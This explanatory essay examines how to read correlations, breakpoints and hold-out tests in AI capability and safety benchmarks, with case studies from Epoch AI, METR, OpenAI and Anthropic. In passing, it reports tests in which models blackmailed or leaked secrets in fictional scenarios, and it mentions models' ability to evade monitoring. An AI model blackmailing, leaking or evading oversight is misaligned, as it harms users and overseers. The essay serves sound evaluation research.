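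Here accuracy is the share of right answers among those given with the same confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. In this case the high correlation is a correct sign that the metric partly measures accuracy.

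For other benchmarks, a high correlation shows only that a higher score from a more capable model is poor evidence of work aimed specifically at safety. The property may still be real, and the test may still measure something besides capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and Ren and colleagues expect that a safety property that rises with capability will probably improve as models are scaled up. Developers with large compute budgets may also spend more on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if compute did nothing for safety. Even with a correlation of 0.8, two equally capable models can score differently on the test.

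Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, since a test with random scores would have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation can also come from a test of capability. WMDP, for example, measures dangerous knowledge, and its correlation is negative only because the researchers count less knowledge as safer. They still consider it suitable for safety work, since a developer can't raise the score just by training a more capable model.

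A more direct check is to apply a safety method to one model and see whether its safety score improves while its capability score stays the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model fixed would last, because researchers in other areas have dropped similar controls once a benchmark became popular. They prefer metrics that separate safety from capability by design, such as calibration error.

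## Few models, narrow ranges and apparent breaks in trend

Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is large for this field. Many correlations between compute and capability, or between benchmarks, are based on ten or fewer models, and chance alone can produce a high coefficient in a sample that small.

### The margin of error of a correlation

The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a transformation that gives a confidence interval for a correlation:

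z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Chance variation in r is skewed near 1 and −1 because r cannot go beyond those values. The transformed value z has no such limits, and its errors are roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent observations. For a 95% interval, the analyst takes z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors and converts both results back to correlations.

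For a correlation of r = −0.64 across n = 7 models, Fisher's z is −0.758, with a standard error of 1/√4, or 0.5. The 95% interval for z is therefore −1.738 to 0.222, which corresponds to −0.94 to 0.22 for r. With only seven models, the data are compatible with anything from an almost perfect negative relation to a weak positive one.

| Independent models | 95% interval if r = 0.5 | 95% interval if r = 0.9 |
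|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 | 0.46 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

These intervals are for Pearson correlations, and those for Spearman correlations are slightly wider. If the models are related, n should be the effective sample size.

### A trade-off among seven models

The correlation of −0.64 comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and picks out the unsafe ones. Another, AgentHarm, scores how much of each harmful task a model completes. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records tended to complete more of the harmful tasks.

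With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, with Fisher's confidence interval running from −0.45 to 0.48. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Correlations that large would appear about as often in groups of seven models if the scores were unrelated. The later, 18-model figure is also imprecise, since leaving out one developer's models at a time moves it between −0.22 and +0.39.

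Even the confidence interval can be misleading. Among the first nine models, the same R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU accuracy, with a Fisher interval of 0.43 to 0.97. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16, well outside that interval. Fisher's formula accounts only for chance variation when independent models are drawn at random from one population. But researchers test the models that are available and affordable, and they are more likely to pursue a correlation that happens to be large.

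Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, avoiding these behaviors had a correlation of −0.44 with general knowledge, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. Among six newer models, the correlation was +0.54. Before testing 13 more, the researchers recorded a prediction that the correlation across all 40 models would be between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The correlation was −0.16, but its interval, −0.54 to 0.22, still included −0.44, so nearly doubling the sample did not settle whether the relation was weaker than it first appeared.

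### Narrow ranges of compute

A correlation also depends on how widely the models differ in compute. Suppose scores rise by 10 points per tenfold increase, and individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected correlation is

r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²)

where b is the slope, s is the standard deviation of log compute and σ is the scatter. The table assumes that the models are spread evenly over the range. Its last column gives the number of models at which Fisher's interval around that correlation would just exclude zero.

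| Range of compute | Correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five orders of magnitude | 0.94 | 5 |
| Two orders | 0.76 | 7 |
| One order | 0.50 | 16 |
| Half an order (a factor of 3.2) | 0.28 | about 50 |

Statisticians call this range restriction. Compute has the same effect in every row, and only the sample differs. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the training compute of leading models increases by half an order of magnitude in about ten months. A sample of one year's leading models could therefore show almost no correlation between compute and capability, even if the effect of compute on capability had not changed.

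The reverse mistake is to use a high correlation over a wide range to choose between similar models. In this example, a model trained with 3.2 times the compute of another scores 5 points higher on average but outscores the other only about 76% of the time.

A narrow range of compute makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it, so slopes are easier to compare between studies than correlations. Selecting models by their scores, for example by keeping only those above 60%, usually makes the slope too shallow, because the small models that remain are the ones that did unusually well for their compute.

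Correlations between benchmarks can also rest on few models. Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. For a pair with only five models in common, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.43 to 0.98.

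Epoch AI warns that the choice of models matters substantially, because general capability rises with both training compute and release date. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any benchmark would rank in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ from those of other benchmarks more often even if it measured much the same ability. The median of 0.73 is good evidence that benchmarks agree about large differences between models, but much weaker evidence about whether they agree on the order of this year's best models.

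### The dispute over Gopher's gains

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance (2022) tested whether tasks on which scores rose quickly from one model to the next would keep improving quickly. For each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, Vance compared the gain from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters with the gain from there to Gopher, which has 280 billion. The correlation was about zero. It was also about zero for the subjects in MMLU and for gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, R² was 0.04.

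Vance had expected a positive correlation if some tasks are simply easier to learn than others, and a negative one if the scores were mostly noise. The negative correlation arises for the same reason as between successive changes in noisy checkpoint scores, since the two gains share the middle model. Suppose each task's true gain is the same in both steps, and these true gains have a standard deviation of s across tasks. If every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the expected correlation between successive gains is

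r = (s² − σ²) / (s² + 2σ²)

With noise alone, s is zero and the correlation is −0.5. When s equals σ, the correlation is zero, even though some tasks do improve faster than others. When s is twice σ, the correlation is 0.5. The formula also fits the post's finding that successive gains were negatively correlated among the smallest Gopher models, whose scores on many tasks were close to chance.

Vance reasonably thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel exactly every time, but a correlation near zero doesn't require that. Several commenters pointed out that performance on a task tends to follow an S-curve, and that different tasks start to improve rapidly at different scales. Performance on one task may improve almost entirely below 7 billion parameters, and on another almost entirely above. The true gains in the two steps could then be large and unrelated, even though each task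 follows a smooth curve that more closely spaced models would reveal. Vance repeated the analysis with log-odds, to reduce the effect of floors and ceilings, and still found no correlation.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the analysis had a sample size of 1, not 62 (the number of tasks). Splitting each task into its individual questions would not raise the sample size to 100,000. All the gains come from the same few training runs, so a quirk of the 7-billion-parameter model, such as unusual skill at arithmetic, affects many tasks at once.

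Whether Gwern is right depends on the claim. For a claim about these models, the tasks are the observations, although related tasks are not fully independent. With 62 independent tasks, a measured correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.25. For a claim about AI progress in general, the models are the observations, and Vance had very few. Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla doesn't test scaling with compute, because both were trained with the same amount. That leaves two model families, with three sizes in each comparison.

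An analyst could remove part of the negative bias by using half of each task's questions to measure the first gain and the other half to measure the second. Training the middle model twice, and using one copy for each gain, would also remove the effect of its quirks. Neither change would make individual tasks easy to forecast. Vance's result is compatible with smooth progress in overall scores, because the separate rises on individual tasks average out.

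### When a second line is worth adding

Analysts sometimes report that a trend has changed slope. The simplest model of such a break is two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint. Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, because giving both the same slope reproduces the single line. A better fit is therefore not evidence of a break unless the analyst has accounted for the extra parameters.

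A common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, where lower is better:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

RSS is the sum of squared distances from the fitted line, n is the number of points and k is the number of fitted constants. A single line has two constants, while two connected segments have four, including the date of the break.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this test to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The dataset has 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but the paper fits the trend only to the 17 that set a new record. The best breakpoint among 5,000 candidate dates was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. With 17 models, the two extra constants add 2 ln 17, or about 5.7, to the BIC. The better fit subtracts about 9.1, so the BIC fell by 3.4, from 50.4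 to 47.0.

This is moderate evidence for a break. BIC penalizes the break date as if it were an ordinary parameter, which is probably too small a penalty for a date chosen as the best of 5,000. It also treats the 17 records as independent. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-segment model had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. This resampling measures how much the result depends on particular AI models. Estimating how often chance would produce such a break would require generating artificial data around a single straight line and running the same search on them.

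A correlation would not have revealed the break. The published figures imply that a single line through the 17 points has an R² of about 0.94, so the correlation between the index and the date is 0.97, even though the slope nearly doubles partway through. The correlation with log compute would be just as high if compute had grown at a steady rate.

### Dating the break

The date of a break is usually less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break in its index and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes.

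The date of the apparent break in METR's time horizons is also uncertain. One analyst repeatedly removed a random fifth of the record-setting models and fitted two segments to the logarithms of the remaining horizons. The median break was in late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. The 5th and 95th percentiles were the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024. The true uncertainty is larger, because the samples share most of their models. For many statistics, the spread after removing a fifth of the data is only about half the standard error. Epoch AI's own fit put the break in October 2024, later than the 95th percentile.

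The difference between April and October matters because OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, could have started a speedup in October but not one in April.

The shape of the fitted line may explain part of the disagreement. In data that run into August 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If reasoning models also brought a one-off jump of 4 points in September 2024, the steeper line would meet the shallower one in March when extended backwards, half a year before the jump. A fit with two connected segments can't include a jump, so its best breakpoint would tend to fall near March, even though nothing changed until September.

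Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tests eight curve shapes on four metrics, fitting each curve to earlier models and checking its predictions for the following six months. On the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This description doesn't require searching for a break date, because each model is assigned to a line by its type. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish that the change was sudden.

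The fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning tasks, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work, but the WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate break. The other three metrics are not independent evidence of acceleration, because they cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have trained models most intensively.

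### Early readings and later data

A trend based on few points can still turn out to be right. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. That suggestion was based on only six data points, according to the post *METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR's next version, which had more long tasks, gave a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 models alone. The 2025 figure is the better confirmation because it excludes the 2024 models that first suggested the change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

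Other early readings have been less accurate. An S-curve fitted to the horizons in minutes had its midpoint at 6 June 2025, so each month after that should have added less than the one before. Instead, the horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The post on METR's horizons predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and one commenter already saw a slowdown in the 80% horizon, the task length that a model completes four times out of five. The November estimate for the 50% horizon shows no slowdown so far.

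A more recent apparent break is still unresolved. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval for that estimate is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

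Epoch AI's public index covers all developers, so it is only a rough comparison. The record score rose by 13.7 points between September 2024 and October 2025, or 12.8 points a year. It rose by another 12.2 points by June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That is 18 points a year measured to that release, or 15 measured to early August, when no model had yet beaten it. Because there are so few records, changing the end date alone reduces the apparent speed-up from about 40% to under 20%. The same caution applies to the apparent break in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in early 2026.

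### The strongest of many correlations

Searching thousands of dates for the best break is one example of a wider problem. An analyst who tries many correlations and reports the strongest will usually overstate it. Suppose someone correlates compute with 20 metrics that are unrelated to compute and to one another. The largest of the 20 correlations will typically be about 0.8 with seven models, just under 0.5 with 20 models and about 0.2 with 100.

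Seeing only significant results also makes real correlations look stronger than they are. If the true correlation is 0.3 and each study has 20 models, an observed correlation must exceed 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. About a quarter of studies will find one that does, and those correlations will average about 0.55. A reader who sees only those studies would conclude that the relation is nearly twice as strong as it is.

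Choosing how to score a single benchmark can also change the result. Wang and colleagues correlated R-Judge with their blackmail and leaking test in the same 18 models, after adjusting for general knowledge. The correlation was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored on harmless records, −0.46 on unsafe ones and +0.19 when both counted equally. None of these was significant. A researcher who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could have presented the first as a promising sign or the second as a trade-off.

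If a study lists every correlation it tested, readers can correct for the number of tests. Wang and colleagues report nine correlations between safety scores and outside tests, again adjusted for general knowledge. The strongest, between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, was 0.72, with a p-value of 0.0005. Multiplying the p-value by nine, a simple and cautious correction, gives about 0.005, so the number of tests alone is unlikely to explain the result. The interval for the correlation is still wide, at 0.17 to 0.97 when they resample whole developers. Some correlation is also expected, because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

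## When post-training changes capability but not pretraining loss

Pretraining compute raises benchmark scores by lowering loss, and compute predicts loss more reliably than loss predicts scores. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was made shortly after the run began, without any partial results, and was very close to the final loss.

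Post-training loosens the link between pretraining loss and capability. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The pretraining loss stays the same because developers measure it on the base model, and the pretraining compute doesn't change either. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools) lets it apply the knowledge.

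On a chart of scores against pretraining compute, reinforcement learning moves a model straight up. Its effect on the fitted line depends on which models receive it. Suppose four base models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 110, 120, 130 and 140 on a capability index. If reinforcement learning adds 15 points to the two largest, the slope rises from 10 to 16 and the correlation stays high at 0.98. If it adds 15 points to the two smallest instead, the slope falls to 4 and the correlation to 0.80.

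### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase that was kept out of training. OpenAI has long relied on this kind of test. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among the team behind that model, quotes a remark that the internal codebase is a very good test because the team knows it is not public. It also quotes a joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

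GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models went below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model with a loss of L gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e⁻ᴸ, which is about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

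Pachocki argues for measuring progress by loss because, in his view, most of the techniques AI developers use harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

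OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training FLOP. Without that chart, readers can't separate the effect of more compute from the effects of better algorithms or of training data that more closely resembles the test.

### The faster fall in 2026

In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected line segments to the loss record of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

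The slope before 2026 averages over an uneven decline in loss, most of which came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, had a lower loss than either, about the same as GPT-5.5 in 2026.

Scaling up an unchanged recipe should make loss fall more and more slowly. The notes on GPT-4.5 allow a rough check. The team treated each whole version number as a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number is about tenfold. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If the drop kept shrinking by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase, loss would level off near 0.85. Later models are well below that, so either something besides scale improved or the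 early values are not comparable with the later ones.

A backlog of research could account for the improvement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and then used available computing power for which it had previously lacked a working recipe. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming certainty, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

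Anthropic's record gives some support to the backlog explanation. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If the backlog explanation is right, some of OpenAI's acceleration is recovery from a stall, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a lasting increase in the pace of research would keep the loss falling quickly.

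Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.859 in the old units, and the fall from GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. This correction would make the earlier slope steeper and the ratio of 7.1 smaller. It would not affect the fall after February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again around then.

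OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard stretch raises all the losses together and largely cancels out in comparisons between models. The content of the test is a bigger problem than its size. Ord has also objected that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, which would make loss on code fall faster than loss on text in general.

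### Equal loss and unequal capability

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic responded in December 2026, when Kaplan published the company's own loss curve from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

Kaplan objects to basing limits on loss mainly because loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) also lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

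| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Trained to reason at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | no |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | no |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but ranked third on the index.

The average loss is 0.8965 and the average index score is 138.875. Multiplying each model's two distances from these averages and adding the products gives 0.03225. The squared distances add up to 0.000563 for loss and 260.2 for the index, so

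r = 0.03225 / √(0.000563 × 260.2) = 0.08

If the index followed loss, the correlation would be close to −1, because models with lower loss would score higher. Loss alone therefore does not determine the index across these four models. GPT-4o and o1 would have been enough to establish this, because they have the same loss but their scores differ by 15.5 points.

These models are useless for estimating how closely loss and capability go together in general. With four independent models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.08 runs from −0.95 to 0.97. Leaving out GPT-4.5 changes the correlation to −0.73, entirely because of o3's 0.002 advantage in loss. If the three Sonnets had exactly equal losses, their correlation would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Kaplan also picked these models to show that large gains may not show up in loss. That is a fair way to make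 the point, but choosing models because they depart from a relation makes the relation look weaker than it is.

The same table offers weak evidence that loss matters when post-training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points, or about 3.6 points for every 0.01 drop in loss. At that rate, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than 1 of the 22 points between them.

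Two models are also too few to establish the rate, and it predicts much faster progress than occurred in 2026. At that rate, a loss falling by 0.156 a year would raise the index by 56 points a year, but the highest score on Epoch AI's index, which has a similar scale, rose at 15 to 18 points a year between October 2025 and the summer of 2026.

### Estimates from open models

A better estimate needs more models, chosen without regard to whether they fit the relation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took every open-weight reasoning model with a known base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, except one that was too large to run. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the base models' losses directly, adjusted them for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

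index = constant − bL + ct

where L is the loss and t is the release date in years. The fit has an R² of 0.90, and c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Two models with the same base loss, released a year apart, would thus typically differ by about 7 points. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at constant loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

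Ivanov measured loss on text from after all the models' training cutoffs, using three mixes of web text, code and miscellaneous material. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the choice of mix hardly affected the result. For open models, this weakens Ord's objection about code. The objection could still apply to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's test comes from a single codebase and its data mixture may have changed more.

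The 6.9 points reflect more than reinforcement learning, because the date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months without lowering loss, including the use of more computation when a model answers. Epoch AI similarly notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another in the first reasoning models. The 52% figure can also vary. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz attributes almost all of its progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

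In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR sees no break at that time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index. In a note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues suggest that models may differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to write longer answers. The indices allow models to use output tokens flexibly, so a score depends on this ability as well as on base loss, and the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models. If gains from longer answers slowed just as gains in prediction sped up, the index could keep rising at much the same pace. This explanation fits the trends, but the note offers it only as a possibility, and the mismatch alone can't show what caused it.

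The timing of reinforcement learning also differs between developers. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist splits Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger asks why the acceleration METR found at Anthropic should be more than the same reinforcement-learning speed-up, a year later. This is a serious alternative to the view that AI itself is speeding up the research. However, reinforcement learning doesn't lower the loss of an already trained base model. If Anthropic's loss really has been falling faster in 2026, its pretraining has improved too, and the later arrival of reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation.

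### What each company infers

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less about the evidence than their examples suggest. In his post, Pachocki acknowledges that written-out reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, and he calls for limits based on other measurements as well as loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

A forecast of pretraining loss remains useful because reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Training can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 100 will succeed. If a better base model succeeds once in 50, the chance is about 87%, so training has a correct solution to reinforce far more often. A team that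 plans to apply the same post-training to two base models therefore has good reason to prefer the one with the lower loss, though it can't predict from the loss how high either model will score.

They disagree mainly about how much weight a limit should put on loss. Kaplan objects that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A developer that wanted to stay within a limit would have a reason to look for subtler versions of this trick.

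Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems and could be more dangerous. Lorica notes that developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan instead proposes tracking several quantities, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also says that Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others.

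By Ivanov's rough estimate, a strict cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the rate at which capability rises, even if developers put no more effort into post-training than before, and they would have a strong incentive to put in more. The estimate assumes that the result for open models carries over to the leading closed ones, which Ivanov considers far from certain.

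## Testing a trend by predicting models outside the fit

A shared trend, related models or a lucky choice of metric can each produce a high correlation. A harder test is to fit the trend to some models, predict the scores of others and check the predictions. The curve fits the first group closely partly because the analyst chose its constants to bring it near their scores, but the models left out had no influence on those constants.

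Equally good fits can also diverge widely beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to four published sets of models, including Delphi. They searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those found by the usual procedure, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute budget in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread arises because the usual search often stops short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. The data used for fitting give almost no reason to prefer either curve, but testing a single much larger model could rule one out.

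### Which models to leave out

The easiest method is random hold-out, which hides a random share of the models and predicts their results from the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used it to check whether its capability scores predict METR's time horizons. A line fitted to about 60% of the models predicted the other 40% with an R² of 0.85. This is a fair check that the two measures agree, but it doesn't test how well the line predicts future models, because the hidden models were, on average, no newer or larger than the ones in the fit.

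Random hold-out especially overstates predictive accuracy when close relatives of the hidden models stay in the fitting set. Suppose a sample contains five fine-tuned versions of each base model. The base models typically lie 8 points above or below the trend, and the versions of one base differ from each other by about 2 points. An analyst who fits a separate level for each base and hides one version at random can predict it from its four siblings, with a typical error of 2.2 points. If the analyst hides all five versions, they must be predicted from the trend alone, and the typical error rises to 8.2 points. The smaller error therefore applies only to new versions of base models already in the fitting set. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) found this problem in results from BIG-bench, where random splits made prediction look easy because nearly identical records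 stayed in the fitting set.

A straight line has only two constants, so it can't memorise base models and gains much less from their relatives. But random hold-out doesn't test the line beyond the range of the data. For that, the analyst has to hide the largest models. *Skaling* (2026) uses random splits and also hides the three largest model sizes, the three largest amounts of training data for each remaining size, and seven further runs of up to 25 billion parameters that exceed the rest in both size and data.

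Moving the cut-off between fitted and held-out models shows how large the fitted models need to be to predict larger ones accurately. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to models of up to 30 million parameters had a typical error in loss of about 5% on those models and 8% on larger ones. Once the fit included models of 60 million parameters, both errors were about 5%.

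Prediction errors can still grow as models get further beyond the fitted range. *Meta Models* (2026) predicted the losses of Delphi models by fitting the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and then training a machine-learning model to correct its errors. When the researchers hid one budget at a time among the 81 small runs, the mean error was 0.004. For larger models, it was 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³, which is 333 times the largest budget in the fit. The last figure comes from only one run, but the test within the range of the data did not reveal that the error could grow this much.

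For public models, the analyst can instead fit the trend to earlier releases and predict later ones. This tests whether the trend holds when training recipes change, which a controlled family can't show because its recipe is fixed. But a later release may be a fine-tuned copy of an old base model, so splitting by date can still leave related models on both sides of the split.

### An early test from 2023

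Epoch AI published one of the early tests of this kind in June 2023, using 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. The test predates reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

The models Epoch AI studied differed in how they divided compute between size and data. Epoch AI therefore converted each model's parameter and token counts into an expected loss, and then into "scaled compute", the compute that a well-balanced model would need to reach that loss. With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, Gopher's scaled compute is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what it used, because it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Epoch AI then held out the models with the lowest losses, fitted an S-curve from loss to benchmark score on the rest, and used it to predict the held-out models' scores.

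For whole benchmarks, the mean error was 6 percentage points when predicting up to one order of magnitude of compute ahead, and it grew with distance. Forecasts worked only if some of the fitted models had already made progress on the benchmark. Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones. These forecasts still beat both chance and a simple average for each task. Epoch AI thought earlier analyses had found scores unpredictable because they covered only a few models.

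### Predicting the best scores of the next quarter

A larger test by Zhang and colleagues, from February 2026, used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 2,400 that they evaluated themselves. Most were post-trained versions of far fewer base models. Many of these versions are poor or were built for another purpose, so the average score at a given level of compute is weak evidence of what a developer could achieve. Zhang and colleagues therefore modelled the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute.

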